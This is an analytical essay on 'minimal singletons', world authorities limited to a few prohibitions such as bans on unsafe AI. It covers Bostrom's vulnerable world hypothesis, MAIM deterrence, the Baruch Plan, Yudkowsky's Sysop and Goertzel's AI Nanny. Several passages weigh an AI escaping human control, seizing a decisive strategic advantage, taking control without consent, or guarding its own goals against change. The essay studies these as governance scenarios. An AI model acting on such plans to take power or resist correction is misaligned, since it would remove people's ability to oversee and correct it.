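# Minimal singletons: a single authority limited to a few prohibitions after advanced AI

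## What a singleton is and what would make one minimal

A minimal singleton is a hypothetical world order in which one authority holds supreme power and uses it only to enforce a short list of prohibitions, such as bans on unsafe AI and weapons of mass destruction. Governments, companies and individuals decide everything else. The enforcer, which detects and stops breaches, could be human officials, an AI system or both.

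The idea of a minimal singleton combines two older ideas. Political philosophers have long discussed the night-watchman state, which only protects people against force, theft and fraud and enforces contracts. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "singleton" in the early 2000s in writing about the long-term future.

### Bostrom's definition and examples

In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and it can exert effective control over major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. Bostrom took the word from set theory, where a singleton is a set with only one member.

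Both of these are abilities, so an agency must be able to collect taxes and move borders to qualify, even if it never does either. Policing bombs well is not enough without that ability. The domain also has to include everyone within reach, so a government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies could reach it. Several singletons could exist in one universe if they were too far apart to affect each other.

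Bostrom's examples of singletons vary widely. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a superintelligent machine that nobody else could threaten or thwart, or a human mind copied onto a computer and enhanced until it dominated the world. Other examples have no ruler. If all sufficiently advanced cultures came to hold the same basic values, Bostrom would call those values, together with everyone who holds them, an agency. Or a moral code might spread that tells its followers to favour other followers. Once enough people have adopted it and can check on one another, outsiders do better by joining, and the code becomes universal without a police force or a central government.

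A world government in the ordinary sense, with offices, laws and staff, is only one kind of singleton. The moral code has none of these and still counts. Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) also lists a stable alliance of leading powers. *Singletons Rule OK* (2008), by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, adds a federated world government with its own military and, more fancifully, a galactic operating system whose master account is controlled by an 80% majority vote. According to the EA Forum's entry on the term, humanity behaves roughly like one coherent agent in all of these cases.

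Bostrom counts a code as a singleton only if it is prescriptive enough to produce coordinated, goal-directed behaviour across world society. A commenter under Yudkowsky's post complained that the definition is so broad that the world is already a singleton, but that seems wrong, because present-day norms against aggressive war don't meet this condition. A minimal code, which forbade two or three things and left the rest open, might not meet it either, so an organisation or a machine is the likelier candidate for a minimal singleton.

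### Superintelligence and decisive strategic advantage

No government or company today has the two powers in Bostrom's definition. Most accounts of how one might get them involve AI. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, distinguish artificial general intelligence (AGI) from superintelligence. AGI would do most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. Superintelligence would far outperform the best humans at nearly every such task, perhaps by as much as people outperform field mice. The 2,778 experts in a 2023 survey gave even odds that AI would be able to outperform humans at nearly all tasks by 2047. Forecasts have shortened quickly since then. Many people now expect AGI within a decade, and a few maintain that it has already arrived. Rendall and colleagues also note that AI coding agents play a crucial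 role in AI engineering, which is arguably the early stage of a loop in which AI speeds up the development of better AI.

Such a loop could turn a small lead into a very large one. Bostrom calls a lead in technology or other resources a decisive strategic advantage if it is large enough to allow complete world domination. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, part of a reading guide to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, explains that leading projects in the past have typically been a few months to a few years ahead of the next. If progress accelerates steeply, a rival that starts only slightly behind can still be far inferior when the leader reaches superintelligence. A state in the leader's position could move international relations from what Rendall and colleagues call anarchy, a world with no authority above the states, to what they call hierarchy. They warn that a superintelligence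 that escaped human control might take the top place itself.

People disagree about how likely such a lead is. In a guest section of Grace's guide, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that new technologies usually spread before a small group can use them to dominate. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world, which he considered conceivable but unlikely. One reader replied that a group could control the world without outproducing it, since dominating a small, well-chosen part of the economy, such as the armies of all the countries in the northern hemisphere, might be more than enough. Christiano thought it more likely that others would seize the rich newcomer's assets by force. A larger project would need a smaller jump, so his estimate is much less reassuring about a superpower's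 national programme than about a start-up. Against a superpower, nuclear weapons may be the harder obstacle. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, argues that countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even from a superintelligent adversary.

Having the advantage is also different from using it. Readers of Grace's guide argued about whether the United States had such an advantage in 1945, when only it had atomic bombs. One thought that a quick campaign against Soviet cities could have given it control of the world. Another answered that the Soviet Union had just survived losing much of its territory, army and industry, and would probably have responded by overrunning the rest of Europe. Either way, the United States did not try. Yudkowsky notes that an actor may have the option of becoming a singleton without taking it, and that an actor who does take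 it may do very different things with the power.

### Capacity, mandate and conduct

The word "minimal" can describe a ruler's capacity (what it is able to do), its mandate (what it has authority to do), or its conduct (what it actually does).

The political scientist Francis Fukuyama makes a similar distinction for ordinary states in *State-Building* (2004). He plots the scope of a state's functions, from defence and law and order out to industrial policy, on one axis, and the strength of its institutions, meaning their ability to enforce rules, on the other. GSDRC's *the missing dimension of stateness*, a summary of Fukuyama's chapter, notes that people often say "strength" when they mean scope. Scope and strength can change independently. Russia in the 1990s shed functions and lost competence together, until it could neither collect income tax nor keep order on the streets of Moscow. New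 Zealand in the 1980s shed functions and then got better at the ones it kept, partly by putting senior officials on contracts with strict performance criteria. A minimal singleton would go much further in New Zealand's direction, with hardly any functions and overwhelming strength in those that remain.

Fukuyama also notes that a state's strength varies from one function to the next. Many governments can jail journalists effectively but can't issue a visa. This raises the possibility of an enforcer that is supreme at stopping forbidden projects but weak at everything else. A commenter on Grace's guide proposed something similar, a singleton that could hold back dangerous evolutionary pressures but do nothing else well. Christiano replied that such a thing would not be very important, and that it was unclear what it would even mean. His doubt seems justified where force is concerned. An enforcer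 must be able to stop the strongest state on Earth from doing something it badly wants to do, and the same means would be enough to stop that state from doing almost anything else. Even if the enforcer lacked the staff to run a school system, it could give orders to the people who run one.

A minimal singleton is minimal in its mandate and conduct but still supreme in its capacity. Bostrom describes one such arrangement, a superintelligent machine that people would hardly notice in daily life, a "subtle enforcer of certain background conditions" that guarantees security or carries out a few other minimal tasks of government. LessWrong's wiki entry *Singleton* adds that a singleton need not micromanage and could allow many forms of organisation within strict limits. Bostrom thinks some singletons would have the vices of large human bureaucracies, including the tendency to expand their own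 powers, but others might not.

A singleton can also have a broad mandate even if it rarely acts. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom imagines a "rather minimalist structure" that barely disrupts its inhabitants' lives. It can permit novelty and experiment because it keeps the capacity to intervene later if some development turns malignant and threatens its constitution. Its conduct stays minimal as long as it sees no such threat. But if the enforcer alone decides what counts as malignant, its mandate covers practically everything, even if it doesn't intervene for decades.

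Even a properly narrow mandate has to include a prohibition that protects the enforcer. An enforcer that others could overthrow would not stay supreme, so it must stop them from building anything strong enough to do it. The alignment researcher Eric Neyman (2025), in *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, explicitly lists this duty alongside keeping the peace. One reader of that proposal found it hard to believe in a machine that is "in charge of the world, but also really chill". The doubt is about whether such a powerful enforcer would keep its actions so limited. Definitions can show that the combination is logically consistent, but not whether it would last.

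One way to hold an enforcer to a small mandate is for the contenders to promise restraint before any of them has the power. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a victor that uses a decisive strategic advantage to shut down all other AI programmes and, in exchange, guarantees not to interfere in other countries' affairs. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, explain why rivals might agree to such terms early. While neither knows who will win, the United States and China could each promise to respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Each would value a guaranteed 20% of all power and resources above a 20% chance of controlling everything. The expected share is the same either way (0.2 × 100% = 20%), so the argument holds only if the parties dislike risk or value the first fifth of the world more than each later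 fifth. They would have to agree before superintelligence exists, because afterwards the winner has no incentive to share. The promise would then limit the winner only to the extent that something makes it binding.

### Minimal, benign and tyrannical singletons

Bostrom allows that singletons could be good, bad or neutral, and warns that when one goes bad a whole civilisation goes bad with it. The labels "minimal", "benign" and "tyrannical" are more useful if they describe different properties, so that "minimal" does not just mean mildly good. A singleton is minimal if its mandate and conduct are both limited to a short list of prohibitions and what it takes to uphold them. It is benign if the people under it fare better than they would without it. It is tyrannical if it coerces people arbitrarily and leaves them no way to contest its decisions or replace it.

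These classes overlap. An enforcer with a single prohibition, on engineered pathogens, could put a camera in every room and execute suspects without trial. It would be minimal, because minimality depends on how much the enforcer forbids and not on how harshly it enforces its rules, but it would also be tyrannical. If it prevented a plague that would have killed most of humanity, it might even count as benign. A short list of prohibitions is therefore little reassurance by itself. The essay *Singleton: the risks and benefits of one world governments* classes a stable world tyranny with mass surveillance as an existential risk in its own right, since it could permanently cut off most of humanity's potential.

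Suppose a hegemon, one dominant country, polices only nuclear weapons. If it can defeat every challenger, it is a singleton, and its conduct is minimal. But it has no mandate in any strict sense, because nobody authorised it and its next government could drop the restraint. One of Neyman's readers compared the night-watchman AI to the United States acting as world policeman while trying to commit itself to respecting other nations' sovereignty. A hegemon would meet the definition of a minimal singleton if it made such a commitment binding, but not if it merely happened to hold back.

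A treaty body without forces of its own has the opposite problem. Its mandate may be short, but it lacks the capacity for enforcement, so the body itself is not a singleton. The states behind it might form one, as in Bostrom's stable alliance of leading powers, if they reliably act together on its findings. If the strongest member breaks the rules and the others can't or won't stop it, they are not a singleton.

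The subjects of an undetectable AI guardian may have no way to tell whether it is minimal, because one that quietly tilted elections would be just as hard to notice as one that only disabled bombs. If they never notice any interference, they will tend to assume there is little of it. Yudkowsky has this problem in mind when he lists unseen meddling in people's destiny among the things a restrained singleton would not do. People can authorise a guardian that works out of sight, but only if they know it exists.

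Finally, a benevolent AI that enforces the prohibitions and also cures disease is very probably benign, but it is not minimal. The extra task seems to count even if handing out cures does not itself coerce anyone. Medical research on that scale takes laboratories and computing hardware, which the enforcer would have to earn or take from others, and an authority that supplies everyone's medicine can also threaten to withhold it. A separate institution could cure disease without expanding the enforcer's mandate.

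To build a minimal singleton, its founders would have to specify a mandate that covers what is dangerous and little else. An enforcer would have to be able to carry out that mandate against states and individuals who want to evade it. Both the mandate and the enforcer's conduct would also have to stay narrow once the enforcer's capacity exceeds everyone else's. Failure on this last condition would be unusually serious, because Bostrom thinks that a singleton with good enough surveillance and security technology might be perpetually stable.

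## The argument for a single enforcer, and replies to it

An authority that nobody may ever be able to remove needs a very strong case in its favour. The case runs roughly like this:

1. If technology keeps advancing, some technologies will devastate civilisation by default.
2. Separate states and ordinary policing cannot reliably prevent this.
3. A supreme enforcer could.
4. The enforcer would itself be less dangerous than the technologies it controls.

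If all four premises hold, the world would be better off with such an enforcer. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom gives most of the support for premises 1 to 3 but deliberately does not argue for premise 4.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from a giant urn, with no way to put them back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey (harmful in part). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy.

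The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. This condition, the present world order, has three features. States cannot watch and intercept people well enough to make serious crimes virtually impossible. No reliable mechanism solves global coordination problems when vital security interests are at stake. And motives vary widely, with many people and states acting from self-interest and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", willing to destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Devastation means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, about 1.2 billion people today, or the loss of more than half of world GDP for over a decade. Bostrom treats the hypothesis as an open question but thinks it unreasonable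 to be confident that it is false.

Black balls could cause damage in four ways, which call for different remedies. A Type-1 vulnerability ("easy nukes") exists when individuals or small groups can cause mass destruction too easily. An atomic bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, but Bostrom imagines a world in which a battery, some metal and some glass would be enough. The amount of harm matters as much as how easy it is to cause. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could release a pathogen that kills billions, civilisation would probably fall within a few years. Punishment would not deter everyone, and even one person in a million is about 8,000 people worldwide. Stopping those who are not deterred takes policing that can intercept a plot while it is being prepared,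 which could mean constant surveillance of everyone. It also takes some global governance, because the pathogen could come from the one state that refused to police its citizens.

In a Type-2a vulnerability ("safe first strike"), a few powerful actors have the means to devastate civilisation and an incentive to use them. By the mid-1960s the United States and the Soviet Union could each retaliate after a nuclear attack, partly because each believed that the other could not find its submarines. If submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, whichever side struck first might have escaped almost unharmed, and mutual fear could have started a war. Bostrom puts a race to superintelligence in the same class, since a leading developer may have to choose between launching an AI before it is safe and losing the lead to someone more reckless. Better domestic policing does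 little to reduce these risks, and it could make wars worse by giving governments more control over the populations they conscript. The remedy is global governance with the power to forbid the destructive use and inspect for violations.

A Type-2b vulnerability ("worse global warming") arises when a great many actors each do slight damage. Bostrom imagines a climate so sensitive that the same emissions cause 15 or 20 degrees of warming instead of three. Even a saving of less than 1% of income might tempt half of humanity into an action that is ruinous if that many people take it. Here global governance has to compel states that would rather leave the sacrifice to others. Policing matters less, because emissions build up slowly and the authorities can penalise polluters afterwards.

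Finally, a Type-0 vulnerability ("surprising strangelets") is a hidden risk that causes disaster by accident, as when a physics experiment unexpectedly converts the planet into an exotic form of matter. Experts have made errors of this kind. In 1954 American scientists calculated that the Castle Bravo bomb test would yield about 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one isotope of lithium would not contribute. Better policing or governance would not obviously prevent such accidents, since even well-coordinated actors would have gone ahead. A single enforcer would help only if it were more cautious or better informed than the people it overruled.

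Bostrom doubts that the world could wait for a black ball to appear before building the enforcer. Both superpowers accepted that nuclear war was a real danger, yet decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. A biological black ball could come with only hours or days of warning, for example if a blogger worked out how anyone could misuse a new laboratory result. This is a reason to have the capacity in advance, even if the enforcer hardly ever uses it.

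Bostrom offers a pro tanto reason to build a single enforcer, meaning one that other reasons can outweigh, but he does not conclude that the world should build one. He says almost nothing about the downsides of surveillance and global governance, which he takes to be well known already, and he does not judge the overall balance. His reason supports only the ability to suppress acts that nearly everyone condemns and to resolve disputes in which failure would mean devastation, not the ability to make states cooperate on everything else. It therefore suits a minimal singleton. It does not guarantee legitimacy, however, because a single superpower that imposed its scheme on everyone else could also provide the abilities the hypothesis calls for.

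### Coordination problems beyond weapons of mass destruction

Bostrom argues more generally that all singletons can solve global coordination problems, in which everyone would gain if all held back but anyone who held back alone would be at a disadvantage. Arms races are the clearest example, and they are harmful even when no war follows.

The economist Hanson (1998) modelled a stranger example, a race to colonise space, in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*. Colonists land at a star, build up resources and launch "seeds" towards further stars. Nobody enforces property rights, so each star goes to whoever gets there first. If a colony launches N seeds and one in A survives the journey, the colony founds N/A new colonies on average. If N/A is above 1 at the frontier, some colonists can launch fewer seeds sooner, or send them further, and their descendants will pull ahead and become the new frontier.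 This continues until N/A = 1, when the leading colonists are moving at the highest speed they can sustain and have nothing to spare, so colonists who spend resources on anything other than expansion fall behind.

Hanson assumes that colonists' values vary, that colonies act independently and that the race lasts long enough for selection to dominate. Even if these assumptions hold, patient colonists might do better than they do in his model. They could race as fast as everyone else and pursue what they care about once the frontier has moved on, provided that their values survive repeated copying. A singleton would have to act early to prevent the race, because a probe travelling at a large fraction of the speed of light is hard to catch. Hanson (2008) makes the related point that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during one crucial era.

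Bostrom also hopes that a singleton could prevent harmful evolution. The traits that help people or machines multiply may not be the ones that make their lives worth living, and a singleton could change which traits succeed. But this would probably take continual taxes, subsidies or limits on reproduction across the whole population, which is far more than enforcing a few prohibitions. A minimal singleton could end arms races and perhaps control launches into space, but it would have to leave most evolutionary pressures alone, so part of the general case for singletons does not apply to it.

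### Doubts about the danger

Although Hanson's model is a standard argument for a singleton, he is sceptical that small groups are becoming more dangerous. In a 2018 blog post, also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he complained that nobody had shown data with this trend for guns, germs, hacking or any other means of harm. The post quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg, who found that the lethality of the deadliest weapons rose faster and faster until the hydrogen bomb. But nuclear weapons were about as lethal per dollar as an AK-47 rifle, and they needed large support teams. One reader objected that a thief does not pay what the weapon cost to build.

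This evidence bears mainly on Type 1. States' weapons did become more destructive, so it doesn't weaken the concern about a safe first strike. A flat record up to 2018 also cannot rule out a catastrophic technology that nobody has invented yet, though it does make watching everybody now harder to justify. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) offers a mechanism instead of a trend, arguing that once AI systems with the skills of hackers and virologists are widely available, rogue actors will no longer need those skills themselves.

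The astronomer Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, objects to the urn metaphor because it makes invention look random. Finding a fault in a car may seem hopeless to someone who knows nothing about cars, but a mechanic knows how the parts fit together. Ćirković wants researchers to map technologies in the same way, work out which lead to which, and identify the black balls before anyone draws them. Such a map would help an enforcer decide what to forbid. But it would not stop anyone from developing the dangerous technologies, and if it were public, the apocalyptic residual could use it to find them.

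### Specific defences

Premise 2, that states and ordinary policing cannot cope, does not account for defences that could make an attack fail. Cheap, fast vaccines, better protective equipment and air filters could all reduce the harm from an engineered pandemic without anyone watching the laboratories. Bostrom accepts part of this, agreeing that a vulnerability closes when people can afford to stop the damage, and that it makes sense to speed up protective technologies and slow down dangerous ones.

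A more optimistic view is that faster progress of every kind would help. If a dangerous technology is due in 2040 and its antidote in 2050, doubling the speed of research cuts the period without a defence from ten years to five. But it also halves the time governments have to prepare, and factories and hospitals may not speed up to match. The argument also assumes that an antidote is possible. After eighty years there is still no reliable defence against a large nuclear attack, and Hendrycks and colleagues think that biological defence lags behind attack. Defences therefore weaken the case for an enforcer more in some fields than in others. Where they are only late, a prohibition might be necessary only until they arrive, and an authority that could last indefinitely is poorly suited to a temporary prohibition.

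Another option is to reduce the number of people who want to destroy the world (the apocalyptic residual). Ćirković recommends deradicalisation, but Bostrom estimates that halving the residual would cut Type-1 risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows whether a given black ball would require one such person, hundreds, or many thousands. Halving the residual lowers it by about 0.3 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). If the uncertainty is spread evenly over three orders of magnitude, the risk falls by about 0.3/3, or 10%, and if it is spread over six, by about 5%.

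### Concentrated power as the larger risk

The most serious objection, at least for a minimal singleton, is to premise 4. Governments, not lone fanatics, carried out the worst massacres of the last century, often within their own borders. A world enforcer might prevent wars between states, but it would also weaken the forces that limit bad government. Bostrom lists several: rivals can overtake or invade a badly run state, its people can leave, and more successful neighbours can inspire reform. A minimal singleton that left national governments in place would preserve some of these checks on them, but none would apply to the singleton itself.

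Ćirković adds that a repressive enforcer might create the people it is meant to stop. In Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, the scientist Ye Wenjie sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. Ćirković proposes that totalitarianism also radicalises a significant fraction of the apocalyptic residual in real life, so growing surveillance could increase the threat. The mechanism is plausible, but a novel is not evidence of how large the effect is. Even doubling the residual would raise Type-1 risk only modestly, by the same arithmetic that makes deradicalisation look weak.

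Bostrom has two replies to the worry about tyranny. A careful surveillance project begun in calm times might forestall a worse one begun in a panic. And even if the project raised the risk of totalitarianism overall, protection from black balls might be worth it. That depends on how likely and how bad each outcome is. Suppose, for illustration, that an enforcer lowers the chance of devastation from 10% to 2% but brings a 4% chance of permanent tyranny. It removes eight percentage points of one risk and adds four of the other, so it is worth having only if permanent tyranny is less than twice as bad as devastation. Many people would judge it much more than twice as bad, because a civilisation could recover from losing 15% of its people but by definition not from permanent tyranny. The case for the enforcer is much stronger if the black ball would cause extinction.

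Nobody has good estimates to put into this calculation. Hanson worries that extreme but unlikely scenarios are a poor guide to policy, because it is hard to weigh those that favour more governance against those that favour less. He also complains that Bostrom looks for new advantages of governance without looking equally hard for new drawbacks. The second criticism is fair to make of anyone who uses the paper to defend premise 4, but Bostrom does not use it that way.

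### Mutual deterrence

A single enforcer may be unnecessary if several powers can restrain one another. Hendrycks and colleagues propose Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), modelled on the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A state that makes an aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds. They would begin with covert interference, move on to open cyberattacks and then physical strikes on data centres, and as a last resort threaten targets unrelated to AI. The main red line is fully automated AI research, in which AI systems design their own successors. Because every state faces the same threat, none becomes dominant or acquires the power to impose anything else on the world.

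The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that warns of extinction from superhuman AI, doubts that this would work. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) points out that a state could approach automated research in small steps, none of which clearly justifies an attack, and that by the time it had clearly gone too far, its rivals might have very little time left to act. Sabotage also tends to delay a project rather than stop it. Developers can restore a damaged model from a saved copy, and Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In a few tabletop exercises about an AI race, the American and Chinese sides sabotaged each other and both carried on. Delay alone may not deter a state that hopes to dominate the world, so its rivals would have to threaten broader punishment, which would raise the risk of war.

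Other critics focus on what the rivals can know. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, adds that attacks are hard to attribute, and AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliably observing a rival's progress is harder than MAIM's proponents admit. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also warns that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, missile strikes would be the only threat left.

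Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that the escalation risk comes from the race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They argue that attribution matters little because the aim is to disable a project before it succeeds, not to retaliate afterwards. Red lines can stay somewhat vague, they say, since rivals seem unwilling to test how destructive a cyberattack on the American power grid must be before it draws a nuclear response. They add that most projections allow months or years between automated research and superintelligence, which would leave time to act.

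The answer on attribution is convincing. Hendrycks and Khoja largely concede the objection about delay, since they want MAIM to hold only for some years, until states can move to a more verifiable arrangement. *Against racing to AGI*, which is fairly sympathetic to deterrence, also expects deterrence to slow AI progress rather than halt it permanently. So mutual deterrence looks more like a temporary measure than a permanent alternative to an enforcer. If the powers then enforced the new arrangement together, they might form a singleton themselves.

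MAIM also addresses only one part of the problem. It might restrain a few states that have a lot to lose, but it can't restrain someone who wants to release a plague. For people whom threats won't deter, Hendrycks and colleagues rely on nonproliferation, which means keeping dangerous capabilities away from them.

### If only some of the premises hold

The premises can be true of some technologies but not others. If small groups are not becoming more dangerous, there is little case for watching individuals, but there is still a case for an authority over the few states that could devastate the world. If vaccines and filters can keep pace with engineered pathogens, biology does not need an enforcer, though nuclear weapons and AI still may. Someone who thinks only superintelligence is both devastating by default and beyond the control of separate states has an argument for an enforcer with a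 single prohibition.

People who reject premise 4 can still support many measures short of a singleton. Bostrom suggests that a small number of closely monitored firms could provide DNA synthesis as a service, instead of letting anyone buy the machines. Laboratories could run background checks on staff and track key materials. Bostrom warns that these measures cover only some black balls and may work only for a time, but they carry far less risk of tyranny.

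The power a single-technology enforcer needs depends on what the technology requires. MIRI would set the red lines for AI earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips and the concentration of compute in data centres, which outsiders can monitor much more easily than research progress. If a forbidden project needs huge numbers of chips that only a few factories can make, an enforcer might be able to stop it mostly by controlling the chip supply. But enforcing even one prohibition requires the capacity of a singleton if the strongest state already has the chips and refuses to stop.

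## Minimal enforcers that have been proposed

In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it offered to give them up if an international authority took control of atomic energy everywhere. This offer, the Baruch Plan, is probably the closest that a leading power has come to proposing a minimal enforcer run by people. Most designs since 2001 give the job to an AI instead. The main questions about each design are what the enforcer would forbid, what powers it would hold, who could change it, when it would end, and whether it would be minimal.

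### The Baruch Plan

The Baruch Plan grew out of a report that consultants led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer prepared for the State Department in March 1946. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe 2021) explains that the consultants did not think inspections would be enough, so they wanted a UN agency to own all fissionable raw materials and itself carry out every activity with military uses. Bernard Baruch, a financier who represented the United States on the UN Atomic Energy Commission, made the plan more hawkish and friendlier to private industry, and presented it on 14 June 1946.

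Baruch's speech, reprinted in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), proposed penalties for five offences: illegally possessing or using an atomic bomb, illegally possessing or separating material suitable for one, seizing the new Authority's plants, wilfully interfering with its work, and running dangerous projects without its licence. The bans on seizure and interference protect the Authority itself, and even a narrow mandate must include such protection.

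The Authority would own or manage all atomic activities that could threaten world security, and would license and inspect the rest. It would survey the world's uranium and thorium, and it alone could do research on atomic explosives. Baruch thought it could not recognise misuse unless it led the world in atomic knowledge. Running the dangerous plants itself would also make inspection easier, because any such plant run by someone else would be illegal and inspectors would not have to work out what it was for.

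Baruch wanted punishment to be "immediate, swift, and sure", and he wanted to suspend the veto of the Security Council's five permanent members, but only for atomic matters. He warned that a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, which left little time for debate.

Baruch's plan had no end date. He expected the line between dangerous and harmless activities to move as science advanced and wanted it constantly re-examined, but he did not settle who would redraw it. He kept one precaution against failure from the consultants' report, which was to spread the Authority's plants around the world. Zaidi and Dafoe explain that this way, if the Authority collapsed, no single state would hold all the plants.

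The Authority's mandate was short, and Baruch wanted it to interfere as little as possible with existing economic arrangements. But enforcing a few bans meant running much of an industry, and the Authority also had to promote peaceful uses of atomic energy. Baruch hoped that if atomic control worked, the world might go on to control other weapons of mass destruction and perhaps abolish war.

Baruch's plan was weaker on enforcement capacity, since it proposed no army for the Authority. Zaidi and Dafoe think the veto he fought over probably had no strategic value, because the only real sanction against a great power would have been the threat of war. The Authority alone would therefore not have been a singleton.

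### Why the Baruch Plan failed

Much of the dispute was about who would take the first risk. The plan began with a survey of Soviet resources, while the United States would give up little in the early stages and could abandon the process then without losing much. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto". Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, with disarmament first. All atomic bombs would be destroyed within three months, each country would punish violations under its own laws, and the Security Council veto would stay.

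The American government would not disarm first. According to OSTI's *international control*, part of a US Department of Energy history, the government saw Soviet troops as a threat in Europe while its own conventional forces were rapidly demobilising. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, President Truman had chosen Baruch because he trusted him to defend American interests.

Soviet leaders were no more willing. The historian David Holloway notes in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* that in August 1945 Stalin had launched a crash programme to build a bomb. In November 1946 Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international inspection, but within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Forty years later Gromyko was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his.

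At the end of December 1946, ten members of the Commission voted for a report that included Baruch's proposals, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet veto in the Security Council then stopped the plan. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, and by 1959 the superpowers had more than 10,000 warheads between them.

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure overdetermined, meaning it had more than enough causes. By mid-1946, they write, American officials had lost whatever hope they had and, like the Soviets, were negotiating for propaganda. The failure is therefore weak evidence about whether the terms could have worked, since a better text would probably have failed as well. It is stronger evidence about timing, because each government was being asked to trust an enforcer that did not exist yet while its rival either had the bomb or was building one.

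### Yudkowsky's Sysop

An AI enforcer might avoid this problem if it could take control without anyone's consent. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) is a plan for building AI that benefits people and does not harm them. In it, Yudkowsky guessed that the first such AI to far exceed human intelligence would become a "Sysop" (system operator), acting as a single operating system for all the matter in the Solar System.

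Yudkowsky argued for a Sysop using Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, in which most people live as software in independent communities called polises. Suppose each polis has its own superintelligence. If attack is easier than defence, one aggressor could destroy everyone not already protected by strong defences, and if people keep creating new superintelligences, an aggressor will eventually appear. For illustration, if one in 50 were an aggressor, the chance of at least one among 200 would be 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98%. If defence is perfect instead, the rulers of an evil polis could create and torture trillions of victims, and nobody outside could stop them. Yudkowsky thought a Sysop would solve both problems.

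The Sysop would forbid people to attack others or to create and abuse sentient beings. Otherwise it could be almost invisible. Someone who hated interference could do anything with the matter they owned, but if they tried to make it into a laser aimed at a neighbour's house, they would get an "illegal operation" error. The Sysop would still have total physical control. Yudkowsky imagined it sweeping the planet with microscopic robots and offering each person a choice between staying on Earth and becoming software with a six-billionth share of the Solar System. To stop people from copying themselves into poverty, it might require anyone who created a new citizen to hand over a minimum amount of matter, energy or computing power.

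Yudkowsky left the decision on whether to have a Sysop to the AI, not its programmers. The AI would decide from its moral principles and the facts. He treated even the objection that no single entity can be trusted with power as a factual claim. If it were true, a Friendly AI would set up many independent civilisations instead. The AI would therefore judge its own trustworthiness, which is reassuring only to someone who already trusts it. Yudkowsky set no end date for the Sysop.

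The Sysop resembles a night-watchman state in its everyday conduct, but its role would go well beyond preventing catastrophes. It would also divide up the Solar System, and it would have to monitor every computer, because its ban on cruelty would cover tormenting a program on a home computer.

### Goertzel's AI Nanny

The AI researcher Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, thought that nobody knew how to build what Yudkowsky wanted. He proposed a more limited machine to keep the world safe while people worked on the harder problem. His argument has five premises:

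1. Nobody can practicably halt the advance of technology.
2. As it advances, individuals and small groups can do more damage with fewer resources.
3. People will become less and less able to monitor dangerous technology and stop it in time.
4. An AI Nanny is much easier to build than a superintelligence that is very likely to turn out well.
5. Permanent or very long restrictions on new technology are undesirable.

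The Nanny would be connected to worldwide surveillance systems and would control a huge number of robots, as well as robot factories, self-driving cars and the automation systems in people's homes. Goertzel calls its intelligence only mildly superhuman, but he also compares the gap between it and humans to the gap between humans and apes, which is hardly mild. He would build in seven goals:

- a strong inhibition against changing these goals;
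- a strong inhibition against rapidly changing its own intelligence;
- a mandate to hand control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years;
- a mandate to help abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity of common goods such as food, water, housing and computers;
- a mandate to prevent technologies that would threaten its ability to achieve its other goals;
- a strong inhibition against actions that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about them in advance;
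- a mandate to listen with an open mind when thoughtful people suggest that it has misunderstood its goals.

The fourth goal makes the Nanny far more than a minimal enforcer, because even helping to supply the world with food, housing and medicine would involve it in almost every part of the economy.

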